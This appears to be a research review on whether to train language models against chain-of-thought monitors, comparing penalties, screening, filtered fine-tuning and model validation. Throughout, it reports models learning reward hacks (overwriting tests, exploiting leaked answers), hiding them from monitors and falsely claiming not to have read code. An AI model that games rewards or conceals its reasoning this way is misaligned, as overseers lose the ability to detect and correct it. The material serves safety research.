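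The row for the probe shows that a penalty with a coefficient of 1 can have almost no effect. The probe passed its check before training, when Zhou and Tao read it at the end of the model's code. During training, the software read it after an added exchange in which the model stated that it had answered truthfully. The probe's score there was close to zero from the first recorded step, so multiplying it by the coefficient produced almost no penalty. In all three runs, the model hacked about as much as it did in the run with no monitor.

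Zhou and Tao had also planned to train against a language model that read the CoT and the code together, but it failed the check before training. Given a hack and an honest attempt, it rated the hack as more suspicious only about half the time, no better than chance. A penalty based on this monitor would have fallen about equally on hacks and honest attempts at every λ, so it could not have pushed the model towards honest work. Dropping the monitor was sensible, but it also removed the part of the experiment closest to an ordinary CoT penalty.

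### When the penalty conflicts with the task

The effect of a CoT reward also depends on what it rewards. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), whose abstract is quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to predict this effect before training. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the model's outputs and a part that depends on its CoT. The two parts can be aligned, in conflict or orthogonal (neither helps nor hinders the other). They predict that aligned rewards make a CoT easier to monitor, conflicting rewards make it harder and orthogonal rewards do neither. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did reduce monitorability and were also difficult to optimise. Zhou and Tao add that conflicting rewards could preserve unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it.

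A penalty on hacking seems to belong in the conflicting class whenever hacking increases the reward. In the test-overwriting task, the output reward favours code that overwrites the tests, while a CoT penalty would punish reasoning about doing so. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively puts such penalties in the same class. Repairing the tests so that the hack gets no reward removes the conflict, but it also leaves the penalty little to prevent. The difficult case is an environment with a loophole that the developer hasn't found, because the penalty then conflicts with the task and the developer can't know this in advance.

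Reducing λ shrinks the conflicting part of the reward but doesn't remove the conflict. The classification therefore still counts weak penalties as conflicting, but it doesn't predict how much harm a given λ will do. Conflicting rewards were also found to be hard to optimise, so training with a weak penalty might end before the model learns concealment. The model could equally fail to learn the intended behaviour.

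Conflict doesn't always lead to concealment, either. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie always earned more than the truth, but the model became honest when detection was accurate or regularisation was tight. The experiment had no separate CoT reward, so it doesn't test the classification directly, but it suggests that we need to know how well the detector works as well as the type of reward.

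Training that looks harmless can also make a CoT less informative. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that models trained on maths reasoning rewritten in the style of a persona became less likely to disclose things spontaneously in their reasoning, although nothing in the training rewarded concealment. Tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor. A developer might have classed a change of style as orthogonal to the task, so the result is a reason to measure the effect of even a mild CoT reward instead of relying on how it is classed.

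The distinction between voluntary and necessary reasoning matters for penalties too. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) doesn't require a CoT to be a complete account of how a model reached its answer. It accepts hidden reasoning on harmless tasks, as long as a monitor can see what the model used the CoT to think about. By that standard, losing some voluntary remarks might be tolerable when the concern is a long and dangerous plan. Losing them is more serious when the concern is a hack as simple as overwriting a test, because a voluntary remark could be the only evidence in the CoT.

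Anwar and colleagues trained for more informative reasoning using what seems to be an aligned reward, since it favours a CoT that helps explain the model's output. They concede, however, that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to produce reasoning that looks easy to monitor while keeping the ability to conceal.

### What the monitor can see

Josh Levy objected that the penalising monitor in OpenAI's experiment could not see the agent's actions. A monitor that reads only the reasoning has almost no chance of flagging a hack the reasoning doesn't mention, so c in the earlier formula is close to zero. Under that formula, no penalty, however large, could have made honesty more rewarding than a hidden hack in the experiment. OpenAI's result is good evidence about penalties on reasoning alone, but it doesn't show what would happen if the monitor also read the code.

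*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gives some support to Levy's idea that a fuller view would help. It describes work by Anthropic in which a combination of monitors was harder for models to satisfy dishonestly than either monitor alone.

Other results show that a monitor with access to a model's actions can still fail to recognise what is wrong with them. Wong and colleagues' judges could see the code that overwrote the tests, but models still learned to get past them. With a monitor, 29% of those hacks included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% when there was no monitor. Zhou and Tao's language-model judge could read the reasoning, the code and the visible test, but it did no better than chance.

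Schoen's worry about having no held-out detector left also applies to a monitor that reads everything. If the penalty covers both reasoning and actions, the developer needs hidden tests or other evidence the monitor doesn't see to tell an honest model from one that has learned to make its reasoning and actions look acceptable.

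## Whether filtering avoids the problem

Filtering can still lead training to favour hidden hacks, because it keeps removing the visible ones from the data. This can happen even though a filter doesn't reduce the reward for flagged attempts, and so seems to avoid the conflict between a penalty and the task. How strongly training favours hidden hacks depends on what the developer does with the attempts that pass the filter.

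### Four uses of a monitor

| Use | What the developer discards | How the monitor can affect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocking in deployment** | A single action | Not at all, unless the developer later trains on the logs |
| **Screening** | Flagged attempts in a reinforcement-learning update | Only the remaining attempts push the model towards or away from anything |
| **Fine-tuning on survivors** | Flagged samples in a dataset | The model learns to imitate the samples that passed |
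| **Validation** | A finished model or checkpoint | Training ignores the monitor, but the monitor decides which weights the developer keeps |

Blocking an action affects the CoT least, because it doesn't change the model's weights and so doesn't make the model more likely to hide its reasoning next time. But if the developer later trains a new version on the transcripts that were never blocked, this becomes fine-tuning on survivors.

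Selection can also go wrong without any change to the weights. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and up to 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and chose among the responses with an imperfect reward model. In some settings, taking the top-scoring response from more samples lowered the true reward, especially when the reward model had learned from less data or noisy labels. A softer rule, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, matched the best true reward and then stayed almost level as the number of samples grew. This is some evidence that weak selection can be safer than strong selection, although a monitor that only blocks flagged actions already selects less strongly than a search for the top score.

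Screening and fine-tuning on survivors both change the weights, and in both cases the monitor chooses the examples.

### What happens when a model copies the survivors

Suppose 100 attempts consist of 60 honest attempts, 36 visible hacks and 4 hidden hacks. The monitor removes 90% of the visible hacks and 10% of the hidden hacks, and never flags honest work. That leaves 60 honest attempts, 3.6 visible hacks and 3.6 hidden hacks. The next model copies this mixture exactly, and the developer filters its attempts the same way. The numbers in the table are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

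| | Starting model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest attempts** | 60% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| **Visible hacks** | 36% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| **Hidden hacks** | 4% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| **All hacks** | 40% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| **Hidden share of hacks** | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| **Attempts the monitor flags** | 32.8% | 5.4% | 1.0% |

Hacking falls sevenfold over the two rounds, but flags fall 32-fold, so the drop in flags greatly overstates the improvement. Hidden hacks hardly become more common, and their share of all hacks rises mainly because the visible ones have gone.

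There is a limit to how much harm one round of copying can do. A behaviour's new share is its old share, multiplied by the chance that it passes the filter and divided by the fraction of all attempts that pass. Since no chance is above 1, one round can multiply a behaviour by at most

1 / (fraction kept)

The first round of filtering keeps 67.2% of attempts, so it can make any behaviour at most about 1.5 times as common. A filter that drops one attempt in a hundred can make hidden hacks at most about 1% more common in relative terms. By contrast, under the KL-regularised formula given earlier, a penalty can multiply the odds of hiding by exp(λ/β), which has no upper limit.

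Repeating the process doesn't remove the protection here, because the monitor never flags honest work. Filtering therefore can't raise the ratio of hidden hacks to honest attempts above its starting value of 4 to 60, so hidden hacks can't exceed 6.25% of attempts after any number of rounds. A monitor that flagged honest work more often than hidden hacks would remove this limit. If it flagged 20% of honest attempts and 10% of hidden hacks, the ratio would grow by an eighth each round.

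### When survivors also have to succeed

Developers rarely copy everything that passes a monitor. They usually want attempts that also passed the task, and hidden hacks pass the task very often. Suppose that every hack passes the tests and that honest attempts pass 35% of the time, as in the test-overwriting task when hacking began to spread. The developer now keeps only attempts that pass both the monitor and the tests. Again, this is arithmetic:

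| Round | Honest attempts | Visible hacks | Hidden hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| **1** | 74.5% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| **2** | 67.1% | 3.3% | 29.6% |
| **3** | 46.6% | 0.7% | 52.8% |
| **4** | 25.5% | 0.1% | 74.4% |

Hacking falls from 40% to 26% after the first round but reaches 75% by the fourth, when the monitor flags fewer than 8% of attempts.

The limit on a single round still holds, but it is looser. Only 28% of attempts survive the first round, because filtering on the task score discards two thirds of the honest ones, so a behaviour can become up to 3.5 times as common. The 6.25% cap also no longer applies. The ratio of hidden hacks to honest work grows by a factor of 0.9/0.35, or about 2.6, in every round, and reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection over hundreds of updates.

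For the filter to hold hidden hacks back, the monitor has to catch a larger share of them than the share of honest attempts that fail. Here that means catching more than 65%. A developer who falls short has no coefficient to raise and must find a better monitor or change the tasks. With problems that the model solves honestly 80% of the time, catching a little over 20% of hidden hacks would be enough. (The table also assumes that the model gets no better at honest work, which is pessimistic, since improving it is the purpose of the training.)

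### Screening as a penalty that adjusts itself

Wong and colleagues screened out flagged attempts by excluding them from the group average, against which training compares each reward, and by neither reinforcing nor discouraging them. They still applied the KL term to the flagged text so that runs with and without screening remained comparable.

This rule can be compared directly with a penalty. Take the test-overwriting task while hacks are still rare, so that the average reward is about 1.55 and a successful hack earns 3.5. The monitor again flags 90% of visible hacks and 10% of hidden ones. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average push on each kind of hack is:

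| | Visible hack | Hidden hack | Advantage of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No monitor** | +1.95 | +1.95 | 0 |
| **Penalty of 0.5** | +1.50 | +1.90 | 0.40 |
| **Screening** | +0.20 | +1.76 | 1.56 |
| **Penalty of 3** | −0.75 | +1.65 | 2.40 |

Screening rewards hiding, even though it subtracts nothing when a hack is caught, because a hidden hack usually keeps the reinforcement that a visible one loses. At this stage of training, screening has the same average effect on hacks as a penalty of 1.95, which is the amount by which a hack scores above the average and almost four times the small penalty in the table. Because screening never pushes the model away from hacking, even visible hacks would slowly become more common on these figures.

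The comparison changes once hacking is common. If every attempt in a group is a successful hack, the ones that escape the monitor all earn 3.5, so none beats the average and the update is zero. In the same group, GRPO would turn even a tiny penalty into strong pressure to hide, as calculated earlier. Screening therefore works like a penalty that starts at a moderate size and shrinks to zero as hacking becomes more common. By then it helps little, but it also no longer trains the model to conceal its hacking.

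Wong and colleagues' probe experiments fit this pattern. They saw a late shift in internal activity under a probe penalty, but not with screening. The screened models still learned to hack in ways the probe had missed from the start, which is what selection among existing behaviours would produce. They did not test why screening prevented the shift, so the explanation in terms of GRPO's averages is only plausible.

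### Penalties and screening on the same task

*Steering RL Training* compared the two methods on the test-overwriting task, with three 200-step runs for each combination of method and monitor. The penalty equalled the reward for passing the tests. The model's reasoning was switched off, so the results can't show whether filtering would have kept a CoT readable.

| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
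|---|---|---|
| **None** | 79% hacking | 79% hacking |
| **Perfect labels** | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| **Probe** | 0% hacking | One of three runs turned to hacking |
| **Language-model judge** | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs turned to hacking |

The probe was trained on hacks from the same kind of problem, and when combined with a penalty, it limited hacking better than its accuracy would suggest. It was right about 80% of the time during training, yet no run had more than three hacks. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of the three penalised runs turned to hacking. The researchers suspect that the probe also detected early signs of hacking, but they did not confirm this.

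The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks. Its mistakes were mostly false alarms. Penalties based on its verdicts still discouraged hacking but considerably reduced coding ability. With screening, its false alarms instead left fewer useful samples. In one screened run, responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was unreliable, and it began to flag nearly everything. The few hacks it missed then made up almost all of the remaining samples, and hacking became the dominant behavior.

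A run screened by the probe collapsed in a similar way. When the monitor removes more than half the attempts and honest successes are rare, each hack it misses strongly affects the update. Aggressive screening can therefore fail for a reason unrelated to concealment. Across all the monitors, four screened runs exceeded 20% hacking, compared with one penalised run.

Screening's one advantage was that, at the same monitor accuracy, models trained with it solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties. When the monitor wrongly flags an honest attempt, screening discards the attempt, whereas a penalty teaches the model to avoid whatever the attempt contained.

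The 0.9% result for perfect labels now looks too favourable. Wong and colleagues repeated that experiment with ten runs of 400 steps, and in four of them the model began hacking even though screening had removed every labelled hack. The earlier result may have been partly luck, since three runs in a row would succeed about a fifth of the time even if each had a 40% chance of failing. The earlier runs were also half as long, and hacking was already rising slowly in them.

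The failures came from the label, which counted an attempt as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and its solution failed the real ones. An attempt that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem was labeled "correct" and kept its full reward. Training could therefore reinforce overwriting even though every hack was discarded. Once overwriting was common, the model only had to stop solving the problems for its attempts to become hacks. A penalty uses the same label, but it discourages overwriting whenever a hack occurs.

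A CoT filter could have the same problem in two ways. If the developer removes attempts by outcome, reasoning that plans a hack will stay in the training data whenever the model ends up solving the problem properly, and training may reinforce the planning. Removing attempts by what the reasoning mentions avoids this, but a crude monitor would also discard attempts in which the model noticed a loophole, said so and declined to use it. The remaining attempts would never mention a loophole, and training on them could make a model less forthcoming about loopholes without making it more honest. Nobody seems to have measured how large either effect is.

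Wong and colleagues propose to fix this by screening with a very sensitive probe, to remove near-misses as well as full hacks. In the medical chatbot environment, they lowered the probe's threshold until it caught 75% of the false agreement in a test set and 48% of the other answers. Combined with easier questions, the lower threshold reduced false agreement by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and reduced medical accuracy by about one point. The original threshold, which caught only 18% of the false agreement, had made no difference. In the biography environment, the same approach reduced hallucination by only 9 points, and screening did slightly worse than a penalty would have.

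These results give little support to light filtering. The filter that worked was strong enough to discard nearly half the harmless answers, and Wong and colleagues saw no benefit from screening when they used language-model judges. The main evidence for filtering is that it left the models' internals alone, which matters to anyone who wants to keep a probe as an independent check.

### Fine-tuning on filtered reasoning

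Rejection fine-tuning separates the filter from the reinforcement learning. The developer samples many answers, discards those that fail some check and trains the model to imitate the rest. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) notes that discarding incorrect answers this way often works nearly as well as stronger reinforcement-learning methods, so it is a realistic option.

Filters often check only the task's own score, so they miss hacks that fool the score. To build a training set for a programming game, *Countdown-Code* (2026) collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept every one that passed the tests. Of the 15,599 it kept, about 1.2%, or nearly 190, had passed by cheating. A developer who trained a smaller model on such a set would be training it to imitate those hacks.

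Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, added a second check aimed at hacks that the CoT does not reveal. Their models wrote out their reasoning, so this experiment is closer to the CoT question than the test-overwriting benchmark is. In the maths and programming tasks, the prompt leaked the correct answer in disguise, for instance as a problem number. A model could use the leak and still write a plausible derivation. To find out which answers were genuine, they swapped the leaked answer for a wrong one and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

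The detector, GRIFT, calculates the direction in which the model's weights would move if the model were trained on a given CoT, rather than judging the text of the reasoning. It compresses this direction into a short list of numbers (the "fingerprint") and sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A person or, as in the experiments, a strong language model then inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which one contains the hacks. A conventional CoT monitor did much worse on these tasks. On programming, its F1 score, which combines the share of hacks it finds with the share of its flags that are right, was about 10%, against about 80% for GRIFT.

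Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking had taken over, sampled new answers and kept the correct ones that passed the detector. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on these answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on randomly selected correct answers, and on answers chosen by another detector, TRACE. Like Zhou and Tao's penalties, TRACE is based on how early the model can give its answer.

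The next table gives genuine accuracy and, in brackets, the share of answers that were right only because of the leak. That share is the difference between two reported accuracies.

| | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the leak** | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| **Reinforcement learning continued** | 5.7% (62.2%) | 16.2% (65.7%) |
| **Starting point for fine-tuning** | 30.5% (11.5%) | 19.6% (29.9%) |
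| **Random correct answers** | 32.0% (13.8%) | 15.9% (38.7%) |
| **Filtered with TRACE** | 35.0% (12.1%) | 15.4% (51.8%) |
| **Filtered with GRIFT** | 37.1% (8.6%) | 23.3% (9.5%) |

GRIFT cut hacking on programming to about a third of its starting level, and genuine accuracy rose. Fine-tuning on random correct answers increased hacking on both tasks, as expected from the arithmetic above when the task score favours hacks. Filtering with a poor detector can be worse than choosing at random. Filtering with TRACE raised hacking on programming from 30% to 52%, perhaps because the hacks it missed were easy for the model to imitate.

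Even with GRIFT, 12% of the maths answers that passed the filter failed the swapped-answer test, so the model was still learning from some hacks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned from a single filtered set and did not report whether GRIFT could still detect the hacks that remained afterwards. In the copying example, filtering looks best in the first round, and the loss of detection becomes serious later. Their result is therefore good evidence that one careful round can reduce hidden hacking, but much weaker evidence about the effects of repeated filtering.

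On a third task, multiple-choice logic questions, the models could earn reward by guessing. Fine-tuning on the answers GRIFT selected raised test accuracy from 45.6% to 53.5%, compared with 48.3% for fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct answers. Guessing with bad reasoning is a milder fault than a concealed hack, but in both cases the filter must reject rewarded answers that the model did not reach by sound reasoning.

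A developer could also let the model filter its own data. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a proposal by the researcher Daniel Tan in which a language model reviews each of its attempts and decides whether to keep it for training. This might work while the model can recognise its own hacks and objects to them. But the model would not filter out a hack that it mistakes for a solution, and a model that had begun to prefer hacking could keep attempts that contain hacks.

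### Accepting or rejecting whole models

Validation filters models instead of samples. Matt MacDermott begins his argument for it by imagining a developer who has many ideas for training an aligned model, only 10% of which work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. The test is easy to evade, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass while still misaligned.

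If the developer penalises models during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the misaligned ones to turn into misaligned versions that the test can't detect. Almost every model would then pass, and about 10% of those that pass would be aligned. If the developer instead trains without the test, discards each model that fails and tries another idea, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass out of every 100. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned.

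The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% is a judgement about how training would behave. In the scheming model described earlier, the 10% corresponds to a generalisation coefficient of about 0.1, far below the neutral value of 1. MacDermott illustrates the difference with someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence is a fair test, but it stops being fair if a poster offers the money for that translation, since anyone can look it up.

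The limit on copying applies here as well. If 18 models in 100 are accepted, any type of model can be at most 5.6 times as common among the accepted models as it was among all of them. If 1% of training runs produced a model that always fooled the test, such models would make up at most 5.6% of those accepted. Gradient descent has no comparable limit, because it can keep moving a single model towards whatever passes the test.

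MacDermott accepts that validation helps little when few models are aligned and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. Four tests of that quality would raise it to about 14% if their errors were independent. But the language-model judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments lost accuracy together, so a developer should not count on independence.

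A commenter objected that the ideas are unlikely to be independent. Alignment may be easy, in which case many ideas will work, or hard, in which case almost none will. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass either way, so retrying until something passes leaves the chance of alignment at 10%. A pass at the first attempt still means a 50% chance, but a pass after one failure means 10%, and after two about 1%. MacDermott replied, reasonably, that even if alignment is easy some ideas will probably fail, so testing would still help. The truth is likely to lie between the two cases, and developers who retry should be more suspicious of an eventual pass with every failure that precedes it.

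Cost also limits the number of retries. By MacDermott's figures, getting one pass takes between five and six complete training runs on average. A company training its largest model may be able to afford only one or two.

A longer response to MacDermott argued that training on the test can sometimes be the better choice. It starts from the same rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = [P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)] × odds of alignment before the test

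In MacDermott's example, passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 9, from 1 to 9 to even odds. Training on the test may reduce that multiplier to 1, so that a pass gives no evidence of alignment. But if the same training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer is better off than with validation, which reaches only 50%. The response suggests this could happen if the developer trains on the test early, while the model is too weak to fake a pass and its values are still forming. Training can also leave misaligned models more likely to pass than aligned ones, in which case rejecting models that fail would do harm.

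The response also points out that training won't necessarily find a misaligned model's undetectable twin just because one exists, since the rest of the training objective may favour one model over the other. Adding 1 unit of reward for passing the test will change little if the main objective already scores the detectable model 10 units higher, but it can decide the outcome if the main objective scores the two equally. A weak CoT penalty would therefore be fairly safe when, for instance, a model can't carry out a hack without writing down the plan. A one-line hack doesn't require written reasoning, so the task reward doesn't favour keeping the reasoning visible, and a small penalty could be enough to remove it.

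Neither side reports an experiment, so the exchange can't show how often real training resembles either case. Both sides recognise that developers usually look at which models failed when choosing what to train next, rather than retrying blindly. MacDermott thinks this is still much closer to random search than gradient descent is, and notes that overfitting to validation data is usually a smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data. The response recommends learning from failures in this way, since a good test is most useful for showing which training methods to abandon.

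That advice is sensible, but following it weakens the guarantee. The limit of 5.6 holds for blind retries because the test doesn't influence what the developer trains. If a developer reads the flagged CoTs, repairs the environments that allowed the hacks and trains again, the next model should be less likely to hack. Adjusting the data and settings until the flags stop is riskier, because the monitor can't distinguish adjustments that reduce hacking from those that only make models write less about it.

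Choosing among checkpoints from one run is weaker still because, unlike MacDermott's separate attempts, the checkpoints share most of their training. If the run has reinforced a hack that the CoT doesn't mention, all the later checkpoints will probably have it, and the monitor will have no evidence for rejecting any of them.

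## Whether early or brief penalties do lasting damage

Developers who use an early or brief penalty hope the model will learn to behave before it learns to hide misbehavior. For the benefit to last, any concealment the model does learn has to stay within the tasks where the developer used the penalty, and it has to either fade later or be fixable.

### What remains after the penalty stops

The simplified training rule used earlier, in which each step multiplies the probability of every output by exp(ηR), gives a first idea of what a short penalty leaves behind. While the penalty is on, a hidden hack earns λ more than a visible one, so after T steps

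(hidden : visible) = (hidden : visible at the start) × exp(ηλT)

Once the developer removes the penalty, both kinds of hack earn the same full reward again, so both start to displace honest work. Without a KL term to push it back, the ratio between the two kinds stays where the penalty left it.

The next table uses the same invented starting model (90% honest work, 9.9% visible hacks and 0.1% hidden hacks), with η = 0.02, λ = 1 and a run of 1,000 steps. The figures are calculated, not measured.

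| Length of penalty | All hacks when the penalty stops | Visible hacks at step 1,000 | Hidden hacks at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | n/a | 99% | 1% |
| **100 steps** | 4% | 93% | 7% |
| **200 steps** | 2% | 64% | 35% |
| **400 steps** | 6% | 3% | 93% |

A developer who stopped after 200 steps would see hacking fall from 10% to 2% and would probably be pleased. By step 1,000, hacking dominates anyway, and more than a third of it is hidden. Honest work makes up at most 4% of attempts at the end.

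The shift depends only on the penalty's strength λ multiplied by the number of steps T, so a penalty of 0.1 for 1,000 steps shifts the ratio as much as a penalty of 1 for 100 steps. A penalty of 0.1 for 100 steps would raise the share of hacks that are hidden only from 1% to 1.2%. That is nearly harmless, but it would also do almost nothing to stop the hacking.

A KL term that ties the model to its original version makes the shift fade. The logarithm of the shift halves every ln 2/(ηβ) steps, which is about 690 steps at β = 0.05 and about 35,000 at β = 0.001, the value Wong and colleagues used. But the same pull removes whatever honesty the penalty taught, because the end point of regularised training depends only on the reward at the end. Under this rule, an early penalty can at best delay hacking, for instance while developers find and close the loophole. It could have a lasting benefit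 only if a real model learns a general habit of not hacking that survives when hacking is rewarded again, a possibility the rule leaves out.

### Whether honesty comes first

The best evidence for an early window is the run described at the start, in which a penalised model hacked less for about 400 steps and then went back to hacking with a CoT that looked honest. Anwar and colleagues kept the penalty on throughout, so the run doesn't show what would have happened if they had removed the penalty at step 400.

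They saw no such window of honest reasoning on two other tasks. One used hard maths problems with a checker that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The other asked the model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. The reward for the Lean task depended only on whether the translation compiled, so a trivial statement unrelated to the original could earn full marks. On both tasks, the monitor's penalty slowed the rise of hacking at first but sped up the loss of monitorability.

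A better monitor might make CoT penalties safer. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the maths experiment with a different monitor, they first rewrote its instructions to reduce false alarms from 53% to 13%. In two of three runs, the model then hardly hacked and solved about as many problems as a model trained on the correct reward. In the third, it hacked almost every time and the monitor missed it. These runs are the most encouraging result for CoT penalties in the paper, but the new instructions told the monitor about the loophole, and a developer who knew about it could have repaired the checker instead.

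In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for solving equations while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. A 7-billion-parameter model took much longer to mislead a monitor whose instructions allowed for missing steps, but it eventually did so in 90% of cases. Better monitoring may therefore give a developer more time to stop safely without making it easier to know when to stop.

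Applying the penalty before the model has learned to hack creates a different problem, because the monitor has very few hacks to catch. In the test-overwriting task, the untrained model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of cases, and it found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. If each step used 128 attempts, the first 80 steps would include about 10,000 attempts but only nine hacks at the initial rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged 4% of the other attempts, as Wong and colleagues' language-model judges did, would penalise about 400 of them. The model would mostly learn to avoid whatever caused the false alarms. To teach it about hacking, the developer would have to keep the penalty on until hacking became common, which is also when the model would benefit from hiding it.

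### Concealment without a penalty

The harm from a brief penalty has to be judged against what training does to a CoT without one. On the maths and Lean tasks, Anwar and colleagues found that the CoT became misleading even when the model was trained on the task reward alone. The model wrote what looked like a real attempt, often with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole.

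The table below estimates the share of all attempts that were hidden hacks at the end of training. Anwar and colleagues report the hacking rate and the monitor's accuracy, which together give a range for hidden hacks. Results are averaged over three runs, or two for Lean.

| Task | Task reward only | Monitor's verdict added to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Python problems** | 3–8% | 44–72% |
| **Maths problems** | 67–68% | 90–94% |
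| **Translation into Lean** | 69–84% | 98% |

Gemma-4-12B, a model from another family, showed the same pattern on the Lean task. The monitor's accuracy fell from 73% to 17% with the task reward alone, and from 68% to 2% when the reward also included the monitor's verdict.

These tasks made hacking unusually easy to learn. The prompt for the maths problems hinted that negative answers would earn more reward, so the model had little to work out in its CoT. The figures show that concealment can arise without a penalty, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

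The penalty increased hidden hacking on every task in the table, which suggests that even a small penalty matters where much of the hacking is already hidden. The increase was largest on the Python problems, where the monitor would otherwise have caught more than 90% of hacks. The penalty did reduce hacking on those problems, from 96% to 72% of attempts. On the Lean task, however, hacking rose from 85% to 98%, so the developer would have lost evidence of hacking without reducing it.

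Another reason not to dismiss a small penalty is that it can do more damage if the model already hides hacks from other causes. In the KL-regularised formula, pressure to hide multiplies the existing odds that a hack is hidden. A tenfold increase in those odds raises the hidden share of hacks from 1% to 9% if concealment is rare, but from 50% to 91% if it is already common.

However, Anwar and colleagues did not test a weak penalty. On the Python problems, a flag lowered the monitor's part of the reward from +1 to −1, a loss twice as large as the reward for passing the tests. Their results show that a strong penalty adds to existing damage, but not how much a weak one would add.

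### Pressure on outputs can reach the CoT

Penalties on outputs can also change the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) calls this feedback spillover. The spillover is parametric when the model carries the habit of looking safe from its outputs into its reasoning, and conditional when training reinforces safe-looking reasoning because it leads to safe-looking outputs.

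In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles and used a small program to check its answers. They altered the correct answer so that honest solutions always failed, and the model could succeed only by reading the answer in the program's code or changing the code. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the outputs, it almost disappeared from the chain of thought too. The model still read the answer, and its success rate didn't fall.

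Tomek Korbak, who led the position paper on monitorability, pointed out that a penalty on one phrase might simply make the model less likely to write that phrase anywhere. This wouldn't explain more complicated concealment. But lukemarks and colleagues also used a language-model judge that penalised outputs that mentioned reading the code, and the model again discussed this less in its CoT. In most attempts the model claimed it couldn't see the code, although it read the code in the same turn.

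Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the result had many caveats. The hack needed little or no reasoning, the model saw only one kind of task, and honest work could never succeed. The reward was also about as close to a grade on the CoT as it could be without using the CoT as input. With the language-model judge, the score for openly discussing the code in the CoT fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the success rate was also 11 percentage points lower than without a penalty. Shah suggested that concealment might work less well than open reasoning, or that the penalty had partly worked.

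The reply from lukemarks includes a run of 40,000 attempts, compared with 10,000 in the original runs. In the longer run, the score for open discussion fell to 0.05 and the success rate reached 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs. This was a single run, but it suggests that concealment can lower the success rate only temporarily, and that stopping early might have limited the damage.

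*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a later conference paper, proposes a remedy for each kind of spillover and reports better combinations of monitorability and task performance than with regular training. The earlier research note tested using one model (the "mind") to write the CoT and another (the "face") to write the output, so that a penalty on the output directly changes only the face's behaviour. In the puzzle experiment, this brought some of the penalised phrase back into the CoT in 5 of 10 runs. It can't remove conditional spillover by itself, because the face still reads the CoT, and the mind can still get more reward by writing a CoT that leads to a harmless-looking output.

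### When training makes a CoT easier to monitor

Early training can also improve a CoT. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. To measure monitorability, they mainly planted hints in test questions and had a monitor judge from the CoT whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

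| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction following** | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| **All types together** | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| **All except instruction following** | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| **Code** | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| **Maths** | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| **Science** | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures look somewhat better than they should, because they are taken from the best point in the first 300 steps and so include lucky fluctuations. The averages also hide some losses. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions made it considerably harder to monitor on code questions and on a test of whether it was deliberately underperforming.

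If the CoT is becoming more informative on its own, an early penalty could do harm that the developer never notices. Suppose the score would have risen by 0.11 without a penalty but rises by only 0.05 with one. Comparing the model before and after would show an improvement, even though the penalty prevented more than half of the gain. The developer would need a second run without the penalty to see the loss.

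The early gains may not extend to reward hacking. Xiong and colleagues link them mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the written reasoning. A model that attends more closely to its prompt might well mention a hint it finds there without becoming more likely to disclose a hack it invented itself.

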